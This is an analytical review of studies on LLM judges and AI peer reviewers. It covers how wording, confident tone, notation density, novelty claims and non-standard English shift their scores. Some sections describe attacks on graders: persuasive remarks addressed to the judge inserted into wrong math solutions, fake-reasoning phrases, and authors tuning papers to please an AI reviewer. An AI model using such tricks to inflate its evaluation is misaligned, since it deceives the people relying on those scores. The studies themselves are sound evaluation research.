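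An LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, then scored both versions on 29 published measures of review quality, all meant to assess content, not style. Scores shifted significantly on 23 of them. Only seven met the study's standard for robustness, which required any shift to be negligible. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced the same classification for 24 of the 29.

Scores for broad impressions changed most. In one family of measures, comprehensiveness rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale and the overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100, although the rewrites added no substance. Measures of specific features, such as the number of insights or the amount of criticism, were more stable.

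With more than 4,000 comparisons, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. One of the 23 measures moved by only 0.012 on a five-point scale. The shifts also varied in direction. On the measures that compare each review with a human-written one, rewriting lowered every score, by up to 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The study suggests that the rewrites may have lost points because they sounded less like the human reference.

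These findings apply to King and Worthington's ratings because their judge was an LLM, and areas such as "framing" and "theory" call for the kind of broad impression that proved unstable. But King and Worthington had anticipated the problem. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their lead when they compared only reviews of similar length, and again when they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews would probably still have led without their polish, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

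The audit of incorrect claims is also harder to dismiss as a matter of style, because it checked statements against the manuscript. But it weights all claims equally, so a correct remark about a mislabelled axis counts as much as a correct remark that the main conclusion does not follow. A reviewer could score very well by making many safe, minor points, which is close to what the AAAI participants complained about.

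### Good advice and sound verdicts

A review contains advice for the author and, usually, a verdict for the editor. Both large studies tested mainly the advice. RapidPeer told its experts not to dwell on whether a paper met a particular standard, and the AAAI system gave no scores. Neither study would have detected a grader that wrote detailed, accurate comments but still gave half a point too much to a paper full of equations.

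Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers' verdicts are weaker than their comments. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), using the association's guidelines. Four models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted almost two-thirds. Verma puts the conference's actual acceptance rate at less than 25%.

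The contrast may be unfair to the two stricter models. PeerRead, a public collection of papers and reviews from 2018, also contains 137 submissions to that meeting, and the conference had accepted 88 of them, or 64%. If Verma's team used this collection, o3 and GPT-5 accepted about the right number of papers, though not necessarily the right ones. The four more lenient models would still have accepted far too many. The AAAI review system also used GPT-5, so the same model can write comments that authors value even though the reliability of its verdicts remains uncertain.

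The larger gap in the case for AI reviewers is that nobody in these studies was trying to impress one. Authors sent their drafts to rapidPeer for advice, many of them before ChatGPT existed. AAAI authors had little to gain from pleasing an AI reviewer that gave no score. An AI reviewer could do well on average with honest papers and still have serious weaknesses with papers written to please it. Some AAAI respondents feared that authors would optimise their papers for an AI's preferences.

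King and Worthington's proposal for an official prompt would give authors a way to do so. An author could revise a paper, run the prompt again and keep whatever changes made the review more favorable. Many of those changes would be real improvements, such as adding a missing test or explaining something more clearly, but others might be a more confident abstract or an extra theorem. The editor's private prompt would give some protection against tricks that depend on the public prompt's exact wording, but much less against a preference built into the model, if the same model answered both prompts.

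Human reviewers are harder to prepare for because an author rarely knows who they will be, and they differ from one another. Suppose that a needless equation impresses each reviewer with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. The chance that it impresses at least two reviewers out of three is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22,

and the chance that it impresses all three is under 3%. Now suppose that three copies of one model review the paper and share the same weakness. If the equation works on one copy it works on all three, so both probabilities are 30%. Once an author has found a trick that works, they can also use it again on the next paper, and so can everyone they tell. Baumann and colleagues rest much of their case against automated reviewing on shared errors of this kind.

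Human reviewers are not fully independent either, because they have read the same textbooks and absorbed the same ideas of what a serious paper looks like. Eriksson's results suggest that reviewers from a field with little mathematical training could all be impressed by the same equation, in which case adding more of them would help very little. A reviewer with different training would help more, such as a mathematician or an AI system that checks whether the paper's argument needs the equation.

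## Whether difficult wording and confident tone raise scores

If AI graders mistake the appearance of expertise for merit, a text with long words and sentences should score higher than an equally good plain one. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) looked for this pattern in 99,277 journal articles. UK universities had submitted them to the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, a national assessment in which experts in each field score research from 1 to 4.

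Three OpenAI models (ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-5 mini) scored each article on the same scale. Kousha and Thelwall gave the models only the article's title and abstract and the instructions that the human assessors had received, then averaged repeated scores from all three.

Kousha and Thelwall had no individual REF scores to use as a human baseline, because the REF destroyed them and published only how many of each department's outputs received each score. They instead gave every article its department's average. For six health and life science fields, they also had Thelwall's own estimates of what the REF would have awarded 500 individual articles per field. The paper calls these estimates expert scores.

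### Long words and long sentences

The main measure of difficulty was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 13.5, the level of a first-year university student. With 25 words per sentence and 2.0 syllables per word, the grade rises to 17.8. The formula uses only sentence and word length, so it rates "hepatitis" as harder than "qubit", even though "qubit" is more obscure. This makes the grade a rough stand-in for jargon, much like the word counts in early essay-scoring software.

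Kousha and Thelwall then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. These are the results for the 500 articles in clinical medicine:

| Feature of the abstract | Correlation with ChatGPT scores | Correlation with individual human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 0.306 | 0.150 |
| Syllables per word | 0.220 | 0.039 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 0.329 | 0.124 |

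For the last two rows, the paper's text gives the values above, but its tables swap them. The text is almost certainly right. The tables imply that the grade correlates with the scores more weakly than either of the other two measures does, which should not happen because the grade is a sum of those measures with positive weights.

The correlations are modest. Sentence length accounts for about 9% of the variation in ChatGPT's ranking (0.306 squared is 0.094) and about 2% of the variation in the human scores.

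ChatGPT gave significantly higher scores to abstracts that were harder to read in 23 of the REF's 34 fields, and significantly lower scores in only one. Departments' average REF scores, used as the human baseline, correlated positively with reading difficulty in nine fields and negatively in six. In modern languages, philosophy and English literature, departments with higher REF scores tended to write plainer abstracts.

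ChatGPT's scores rose with abstract length in 22 fields, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, but fell with it in seven. The strongest negative correlation between word count and score (−0.311) was in clinical medicine, where the highest-scoring abstracts were short and dense. Many journals in that field impose a fixed structure and a strict word limit.

### What else could explain the pattern

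Some of the gap between ChatGPT and people may come from noise. Random error in a set of scores weakens its correlation with anything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores)

Reliability here means the correlation between two independent scores of the same articles. Averaging many ChatGPT scores removes most of their random error, but a single human estimate keeps all of its random error. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, warn about this effect in their own data, so they interpret averaged machine marks separately from those of single models.

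Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation in clinical medicine. To shrink a true correlation of 0.306 to 0.150, the human scores would need a reliability of only

(0.150 / 0.306)² ≈ 0.24

Corsi and colleagues cite research on UK psychology degrees that found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers' scores on compulsory units. Judging research articles may be harder than marking essays, but 0.24 would still be very low.

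Departmental averages are a poorer baseline than individual scores. When Kousha and Thelwall switched to the averages in clinical medicine, the correlation between experts' scores and sentence length fell from 0.150 to 0.039. They expect the averages to weaken the human correlations only a little, but this drop is large. The comparison across all 34 fields therefore probably exaggerates the difference between ChatGPT and the experts.

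A bigger problem is that articles with long words differ from other articles in other ways too. An abstract about monoclonal antibodies has more syllables than one about a survey of nurses, however plainly its authors write. If ChatGPT overrates laboratory medicine and underrates surveys, its scores will rise with word length even if it ignores wording. Kousha and Thelwall cite earlier work on tourism research in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to papers with complex statistical methods and lower scores to survey research. If such preferences explain the link between word length and scores, rewriting the antibody abstract in plainer words might not lower its score.

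*Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) checked whether abstract difficulty could help explain differences in ChatGPT's scores between male and female authors. It found that in several fields in the arts, humanities and social sciences, abstracts with a female first author had higher Flesch–Kincaid grades, so a bonus for difficulty should have favoured women in those fields. Yet *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) reports that male first authors received slightly more favourable scores relative to the expert baseline in Kousha and Thelwall's research on gender. Any bonus for difficult wording must therefore be small enough for other influences to outweigh it.

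One advantage of the REF articles as evidence is that they predate ChatGPT, so none of them could have been written to please it or polished with it. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI-written papers had higher Flesch–Kincaid grades and a more varied vocabulary than papers by people, so in a recent collection of papers, a grader that favoured AI prose could appear to favour long words.

Corsi and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models and real human marks. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities, then measured each assignment's word count and 32 linguistic features, including vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. The models' marks rose more steeply with linguistic features than the human marks. This is weaker evidence of a fault than it would be for research articles, because student essays are often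 meant to show good writing. But the human markers applied those universities' standards and gave language less weight.

### A scorer that almost ignores reading level

An experiment can separate wording from topic by changing only the wording. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, did this with an automated scorer for a test of personal and professional skills. Students read about a workplace or classroom conflict and explain how they would handle it. The scorer, built on GPT-5-series models, gives each answer 1 to 5 points.

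Walsh and Ivan took 545 answers and had GPT-5 mini rewrite them at six different reading levels while keeping their meaning.

| Average Flesch–Kincaid grade | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42.3 | 2.89 |
| 4.7 | 47.1 | 3.00 |
| 6.5 | 48.9 | 3.05 |
| 7.6 | 48.2 | 3.10 |
| 8.6 | 47.7 | 3.08 |
| 10.5 (original answers) | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| 13.2 | 48.9 | 3.22 |

In one example, the rewrite replaced words such as "acknowledging" and "collaboration" and lowered the answer's reading grade level from 11.7 to 2.5, but both versions scored 4.6.

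Walsh and Ivan conclude that vocabulary and sentence structure make very little difference to scores, which is fair for modest changes. But scores tend to rise with difficulty, and the hardest versions scored 0.33 points higher than the simplest, or nearly 0.3 standard deviations. Part of that gap could come from lost content, since the simplest versions were also the shortest.

In a separate test, Walsh and Ivan added a sentence that restated the scenario. This lengthened the average answer by 77%, from 54.0 to 95.7 words, but raised the average score only from 3.11 to 3.12. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average score to 2.82. Adding one stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental raised it to 3.28, perhaps because the phrase mentions behaviour that the test rewards.

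These results need not conflict with those from the REF articles, because the two grading tasks are very different. ChatGPT had to judge each study as a whole from its abstract, with no data to check and no list of features to look for. In Walsh and Ivan's scorer, language models first look for particular features in an answer, such as a proposal for resolving a disagreement, and a regression then converts those features into a score. Walsh and Ivan built the system on 26,571 answers that trained people had scored, and they chose features unrelated to writing quality, so rare words should do little to raise a score.

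Restating a scenario also makes the text longer but no harder to read, so the 77% result reflects padding rather than jargon. The reading-level test is the fairer comparison, and its small upward drift is compatible with a weak preference for difficult wording. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test. They examined only their own system and note that others could behave differently.

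### How much technical wording counts among other qualities

A grader may notice technical wording and still care much more about other things. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, estimated how much each quality counts. They had 21 LLM judges choose between two answers in 50,013 pairs. In separate requests, each judge also compared the answers on 87 attributes, from clarity to humour. The researchers then fitted this formula to each judge's choices:

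P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve with the difference in scores broken into parts. Each *d* is 1 if the judge found more of an attribute in answer A, −1 if it found more in answer B, and 0 if it gave no consistent verdict. Each *w* is that attribute's weight, and *b* allows for a general lean towards one side. Cao and colleagues scaled the weights so that their average size is 1.

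| Attribute | Average size of weight | Rank out of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 3.94 | 2 |
| Clarity | 1.56 | 12 |
| Confidence | 0.83 | 35 |
| Assertiveness | 0.64 | 62 |
| Hedging | 0.57 | 70 |
| Technicality | 0.51 | 75 |
| Linguistic complexity | 0.46 | 78 |

Technicality counts for about an eighth as much as correctness. This average ignores the direction of each effect, so a judge that marks technical language down adds as much to it as one that marks it up. This is good evidence that jargon is not the main thing current judges reward.

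The formula could miss a subtler effect of technical wording, because it treats as correct whatever the judge believed to be correct. If technical wording makes a wrong answer look right, the formula credits the resulting choice to correctness. The judges also found technicality much easier to assess than correctness. When two of them preferred different answers, they still agreed 93% of the time about which answer was more technical, but only 66% of the time about which had the correct final result. (Both figures exclude comparisons where either judge gave no consistent verdict.) Technicality, linguistic complexity and formality also overlap, so a single preference may be spread across all three.

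Giving some weight to technicality can be reasonable. In the same data, the more technical answer was typically the labelled winner about 64% of the time, and the labels came mostly from people. But people usually rejected the jargon version in the matched pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. Technical answers in ordinary use often contain more expertise, whereas adding jargon to a finished answer mostly makes it harder to read.

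### Marks lost for informal or non-native English

Difficult wording may raise scores only slightly, while non-standard English lowers them substantially. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammatical errors, one with informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored every version out of 10, under instructions to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

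| Change to the essays | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, most changes made no significant difference, except that Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. The small losses in mathematics are meaningful because the models had given most of the answers nearly full marks, which left plenty of room for deductions. A grader that can check the answer apparently depends less on how the student writes.

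The essay results come from only 20 questions and two 2024 models. Jadhav and colleagues also did not ask people to mark the altered versions. Human markers given the same instructions might have deducted points too, because slang can make an argument less clear as well as less formal. Still, a loss of nearly two points out of ten is far larger than anything Walsh and Ivan saw when they changed reading level. Their system's scores barely changed even with random errors in 30% of the characters, which suggests that designers can prevent much of this harm by having a system check for specific content instead of scoring on overall impression.

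The evidence on wording favours a weak version of the claim that AI graders reward the look of expertise. General models that give an overall score rate harder text somewhat higher, but no experiment here shows that writers can gain much by making standard English more difficult. The students who most clearly lose marks are those who write informally or in a second language. To recover those marks, they need to write more standard English rather than add jargon.

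### Persuasive remarks beside wrong mathematics

The effect of tone is easier to isolate in mathematics, because a wrong solution remains wrong however its author presents it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added short remarks addressed to the grader to solutions with deliberate errors from six sets of mathematics problems. The remarks contained no mathematics and appealed to emotion, credibility or a wish to seem consistent. Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5 with and without the remarks.

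The largest average increase among the four judges with fully tabulated results was 8%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on one set of problems, where the score rose from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already giving these wrong solutions about 4 points without the added persuasion, so its failure to penalise the errors mattered much more than the persuasion did.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested was vulnerable, but their results for GPT-4o support a milder conclusion. Of the 42 combinations of problem set and type of remark, 14 raised GPT-4o's average score and 28 lowered it. The largest rise was 4.2% and the largest fall was 6.5%. GPT-4o seems to have treated many of the remarks as suspicious.

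The researchers also tried telling one of the other judges to ignore persuasion, which helped against some kinds of remark but not others. Asking it to explain its reasoning before scoring tended to make it more easily swayed, because its explanation picked up the persuasive language. All the judges are now old models, and pleading with a grader is cruder than the confident tone of a scientific paper. The experiment mainly shows that an irrelevant remark can change a score even when the right answer is indisputable.

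### Cautious and bold claims in real papers

Wang and colleagues' test is closer to what authors do. They selected 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, 25 from each of the conference's four decision categories, which range from rejection to the most prestigious form of acceptance. They rewrote each paper's key claims in cautious, neutral and bold language, and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 score each version from 0 to 10. The table shows the average change from the original paper's score.

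| Wording of key claims | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Neutral rewording changed scores by amounts within the margin of error, so rewriting did not by itself lower scores much. Both models gave lower scores to the cautious versions of strong papers as well as rejected ones. Wang and colleagues describe the bold versions' scores as nearly identical to the originals', but the drop was statistically significant for both models. GPT 5.1 lowered its scores almost as much for bold wording as for cautious wording.

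These penalties were smaller than the effect of reputation in the same study. Telling the models that a paper came from a lesser-known institution lowered its score by 0.85 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.59 with GPT 5.1.

Changing "we show" to "our results may indicate" weakens a paper's claim, so a reviewer might reasonably give it less credit. But the data and results are the same, and a careful reviewer should base the score on those. If the evidence supports only the cautious version, a lower score penalizes the authors for describing their work accurately.

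Confidence had a larger effect in replies to criticism. Wang and colleagues gave each model a firm rebuttal of its review, with no new evidence, and scores rose by an average of 0.42 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.65 with GPT 5.1. They did not test a hesitant rebuttal, so a rebuttal in any tone might have raised the scores.

A later experiment found a clearer benefit from assertive wording. According to Kousha and Thelwall, M. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 submissions to make their claims of novelty either more assertive or more cautious. Five AI reviewers scored the results. Assertive versions generally scored higher than the originals and cautious versions lower, though the effects varied between models.

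The two experiments found similar effects for cautious wording but different effects for bold wording. One possible reason for the difference is that M. Li and colleagues changed how the papers presented their novelty, while Wang and colleagues changed key claims of any kind. A reviewer can check a bold claim about accuracy against the results in the paper. Checking that a method is the first of its kind requires knowledge of all earlier work, so a model without a search tool may accept the claim.

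Kousha and Thelwall tested whether ChatGPT gives higher scores to REF abstracts that claim novelty. They compiled 282 three-word phrases that make such claims, such as "the first attempt", and found at least one in 17.5% of 98,820 abstracts. In each of the four broad subject groups, these abstracts scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on average than the others on the four-point scale. When ChatGPT-5 mini scored originality, significance and rigour separately, the gap was widest for originality in 30 of the 34 fields.

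This result would be expected if the phrases themselves led the model to give higher scores, but also if authors used them mostly when their work really was new. The abstracts with these phrases did tend to rank higher with ChatGPT than with the departmental REF baseline, so honest use of the phrases is less likely to be the full explanation, but the baseline is too coarse to settle the matter. Any bonus from the phrases is small, about a tenth of the distance between two REF grades.

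### How graders treat expressions of doubt

Evidence from other kinds of grader also suggests that caution lowers scores. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised doubt even in correct answers. In *LLM-REVal*, AI reviewers tended to give lower scores to papers that focused on limitations. Such papers may differ from others in topic as well as tone, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled rewrite would provide.

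The results of Cao and colleagues limit how general the effect can be. Hedging ranked only 70th of 87 attributes in its influence on LLM judges, and confidence ranked 35th. Calibration, which means expressing as much certainty as the evidence warrants, ranked seventh, with a weight of 1.94. A judge that properly valued calibration would reward hedging in some answers and penalise it in others, and these effects would partly cancel in a single weight for hedging. However, the judges may not be good at recognising calibration. When two of them preferred different answers, they agreed on which answer was better calibrated only 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

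The evidence of bias is therefore stronger for tone than for difficult wording, but it mainly concerns a penalty for caution. In controlled tests, rewording claims to add hedges lowered scores from reward models and several AI reviewers. The only comparable tests of bold claims gave conflicting results. Carefully stating every uncertainty could lower a paper's score by up to half a point out of ten, but overclaiming may not help an author who already writes with ordinary confidence.

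No human reviewers scored the cautious and bold versions of the same papers in these experiments, so the lower scores show that AI reviewers respond to tone, but not that human reviewers would be fairer. Human reviewers may well share the bias, since Hosking and colleagues found that assertive answers distorted people's perception of factual errors.

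## Whether equations and the look of proof raise scores

Checking a proof takes skill and patience, and a page full of symbols can look rigorous even when one step is wrong. If a judge skips the checking, the score may depend on how rigorous the proof looks.

### Marking university proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses in ten fields, ranging from differential equations to graph theory. Five leading models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1. Where possible, two experts marked each problem and a third settled any disagreement. The experts gave full marks to any complete proof, whatever its method, and a mark of 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

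Seven LLM judges marked the same proofs. The table shows the average marks of four of them.

| Marker | Average mark | Difference from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.795 | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.830 | +0.035 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.855 | +0.060 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 0.878 | +0.083 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.901 | +0.106 |

The figures in the paper's abstract are much higher, up to +0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick and +0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max, but they come from a single field, combinatorics. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 gave scores about 0.15 lower than the experts did, perhaps because they penalised proofs for omitting steps that specialists consider too obvious to write out.

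Averages can also hide errors. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other judge. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. As shares of all proofs, that makes

0.396 × 32.3% ≈ 12.8% wrongly passed
0.123 × 67.7% ≈ 8.3% wrongly failed

DeepSeek-V3 misjudged about one proof in five, and its overall pass rate looks good only because the bad proofs it passed partly offset the good ones it failed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

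Some of this leniency came from judges that found the error in a proof but didn't deduct enough for it. In some runs, the researchers let the judges write a critique as well as a mark. The judges often identified a serious flaw in the critique but still gave a pass or an overly generous mark.

### Proof by intimidation

Gonzalez and colleagues also tested for "proof by intimidation", in which a reader accepts a broken argument because its notation is dense. They measured how much of each proof consisted of LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset symbols and equations, and correlated that share with the judges' scores. They published the result for three judges.

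| Judge | Correlation with LaTeX density | Share of variation in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Max | +0.169 | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.157 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.036 (not significant) | 0.1% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Even for Qwen 2.5 Max, about 97% of the variation in marks is unrelated to the density of the notation.

The test did not control for correctness, so the positive correlations between dense notation and scores may only mean that the denser proofs were better. The paper nonetheless presents them as evidence that judges reward dense notation regardless of correctness. The researchers could have controlled for the experts' marks, as they did in a separate test, which found that judges barely favoured proofs from their own model family.

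GPT-5.2 Pro's marks provide a rough check on whether the denser proofs were much better. They followed the experts' marks fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69, but did not rise with density. Unless GPT-5.2 Pro marks down dense notation, correctness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern for the other two judges. Some of the pattern might depend on which of the five models wrote each proof, since they may typeset mathematics differently. A judge that gave one model higher marks for its explanations would then appear to reward its notation.

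Two lenient judges may slightly prefer dense notation, but the evidence shows no such preference in a more accurate judge. Giving judges the same proof written once in symbols and once in words would be a much better test.

### Papers with more formulas

In real papers, the pattern runs against the simple claim that equations impress AI graders. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had four models rate 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024 from 1 to 10. They subtracted the average rating from each paper's three to five human reviewers:

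gap = AI rating − average human rating

They then compared the third of papers with the highest formula density with the third with the lowest. For all four models, the gap was smaller for the formula-heavy papers. It would have been larger if AI reviewers gave more credit for formulas than people did.

Formula-heavy papers differ from others in topic, quality and authorship, so the researchers adjusted the comparison with a method called double machine learning. They began by training a language model to predict each paper's human rating from its text, always using a version that had not learned from that paper. Other models then estimated the probability *e* that a paper would be in the formula-heavy group, given its predicted rating, research area and authors. A further set estimated the gap that the paper would have in the formula-heavy group (*m*₁) and in the formula-light group (*m*₀).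 The adjusted difference is a weighted average:

difference = Σ e(1 − e)(m₁ − m₀) / Σ e(1 − e)

The full method also corrects for errors in these predictions. The weight *e*(1 − *e*) favours papers that could have been in either group. A paper with a 50% chance of being formula-heavy gets a weight of 0.25, while a theory paper with a 95% chance gets only 0.0475. The method therefore mostly compares papers that are similar in every measured respect except their formulas.

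| AI reviewer | Adjusted difference in gap, in rating points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.097 | −0.17 to −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.139 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.169 | −0.24 to −0.10 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.291 | −0.37 to −0.21 |

These are small effects on a ten-point scale. (DeepSeek's 0.169 is a number of rating points and has nothing to do with Qwen's correlation of 0.169 in QEDBench.)

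The differences stayed negative and significant when the researchers left out the research area, and when their predictor read only the start of each paper. The adjustment does not cover other features of the manuscript, such as the length of the appendix, where theorists often put their proofs. But an ordinary regression that included those features also gave negative results for all four models. The average paper on learning theory had about 27 formulas in its main text, compared with three in the average paper on datasets and benchmarks. According to the regression, that difference in density would lower GPT-5 mini's gap by about 0.28 points.

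Title length had a much larger effect. The gap was 0.74 to 0.91 points higher for papers with long titles than for papers with short ones. The reason is unclear, and human reviewers may just prefer short titles. Still, in these data, title length is a stronger candidate than equations for a surface feature that AI reviewers overrate.

### Why formulas might narrow the gap

The gap shrinks if the AI rating falls or if the human rating rises, and Qin and colleagues' results cannot show which happened. Adjusting for the predicted human rating does not show this either. Suppose people add 0.2 points for mathematics and a model adds nothing. If people give both a formula-heavy paper and a plain paper a 6, the formula-heavy one must be 0.2 points weaker in other respects. The model would then rate it 0.2 points lower than the plain one, which would look like a penalty for formulas even though the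 model ignored them.

People might reward formulas because they look impressive or because they add substance. Eriksson found that an irrelevant equation impressed some readers, but not those with technical degrees. ICLR's reviewers mostly have technical training, so they are more likely to value a real theorem than to be impressed by a meaningless one.

Alternatively, AI reviewers may examine the mathematics more often and so find more to criticise. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. It used a language model to identify reviews that engaged with the mathematics by discussing a specific equation or formal result. The model's labels were 96.6% accurate on a small set of hand-checked examples.

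| Reviewer | Reviews that engage with the mathematics |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.6% |
| People | 42.7% |
| OpenReviewer (a model trained to write reviews) | 40.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.6% |

GPT-5's reviews discussed the mathematics about 90% of the time when the human review of the same paper did, and more than two-thirds of the time when it did not. Part of the difference may be due to length, since GPT-5's reviews were 2.7 times as long as the human ones. But Gemma's reviews were also longer than the human ones and discussed the mathematics less often.

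These figures fit the result for GPT-5 mini, which had the largest negative difference in Qin and colleagues' comparison, but they fit DeepSeek less well. DeepSeek-V3 discussed mathematics less often than people did, yet its successor V3.2 also rated formula-heavy papers lower relative to people. A review can also mention an equation to praise it, and Żurawicki and colleagues did not measure how such comments affected scores.

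Errors in text extraction may be the hardest explanation to dismiss. The human reviewers read the original papers, but the models read text that a program called GROBID had extracted from the PDFs. Qin and colleagues accept that extraction can affect the mathematics a model receives. If it scrambled the equations, formula-heavy papers would have been damaged most, and a model would have had good reason to find them unclear.

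Two details are evidence against severe scrambling of the formulas. The average length of a paper's formulas made no significant difference, although long formulas are presumably harder to extract. And in learning theory, the most formula-heavy of the seven fields compared, the models ranked papers relatively similarly to people. They still rated papers in that field 0.36 to 0.62 points below the human average, even after the researchers rescaled each model's ratings to match the overall human average and spread. Milder damage could lower every theory paper's rating without changing their order much. Żurawicki and colleagues converted their papers with a tool chosen for its handling of formulas, and repeating Qin and colleagues' analysis with such a tool would be an easy way to check for this damage.

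All of these explanations could hold even if AI reviewers don't dislike formulas. But the results make it unlikely that the four models gave formulas more credit than human reviewers did, at least in papers not written to impress an AI.

### Stricter instructions lower scores but barely improve the order

A journal worried about inflated scores might tell its AI reviewer to be stricter. Qin and colleagues tested ten sets of instructions with DeepSeek-V3.2 on all 7,083 papers. The table shows five of these sets.

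| Instructions | Average gap | Average size of error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic review form | +1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| Neutral and balanced | +1.33 | 1.46 | 0.423 |
| Sceptical | +0.75 | 1.12 | 0.403 |
| Selective senior reviewer | +0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| Typical past scores, with an order to mark down | +0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |

The instructions changed the average rating by up to 1.4 points, but the rank correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. The version whose average rating was closest to the human average was the worst at ranking papers as people did. This is unsurprising, because an instruction to deduct a point from most papers doesn't specify which papers deserve it.

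When a conference has a fixed number of places, the ranking of papers decides which ones get in. If a model overrates papers with some feature by half a point, taking a point off every paper leaves that advantage intact. However, the researchers examined formulas and titles under only one prompt, so they could not tell whether a different prompt would have changed those effects. Two prompts may also rank the papers differently even if their scores correlate similarly with human judgments.

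Żurawicki and colleagues' findings may contradict this result less than they seem to. When they changed the instructions, GPT-5's ratings stayed fairly consistent, but the other models' ratings under one prompt barely agreed with their ratings under the other. Their measure of agreement also falls when a model rates papers higher or lower overall, so part of the disagreement could arise even if the models kept the papers in much the same order.

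Detailed marking schemes did not help much with proofs either. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter scheme that penalised using advanced theorems without derivation, and the correlation between its marks and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had not used that scheme, so an improvement would have been surprising, but the small change suggests that the model's marks depended little on the details of the instructions.

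### Phrases that imitate reasoning

An answer can also imitate reasoning. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, asked 17 models to choose between two answers, with and without text that resembled reasoning. The added text was sometimes a short phrase suggesting second thoughts and sometimes an argument for the wrong answer. Half of the datasets contained factual questions in subjects such as chemistry and history, and the rest recorded preferences between answers.

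The short phrases reduced accuracy by 10 to 15% on the most vulnerable preference datasets and typically by 2 to 9% on factual questions. Among the arguments, a brief assertion that the wrong answer was right lowered accuracy more than a longer passage that appeared to reconsider the question, so elaborate reasoning was not especially persuasive. The longer passages may have given the models more to check, or their expressions of doubt may have made the models less likely to accept the wrong answer.

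Models that write out their reasoning before answering were more easily swayed by the short phrases than ordinary models of similar size were. When the text contained an argument, they held up better on factual questions but worse on preferences. They sometimes repeated the false argument almost word for word in their own reasoning.

The experiment is less relevant to grading than its results suggest, because the added text sat between or after the two answers, where a model could have read it as a hint from the person asking the question. A student or scientist can only put such phrases inside their own work. In the tests with short phrases, the wrong answer also always came second, so anything that drew attention to the second answer would have lowered accuracy. The researchers randomised the order in the tests with longer arguments.

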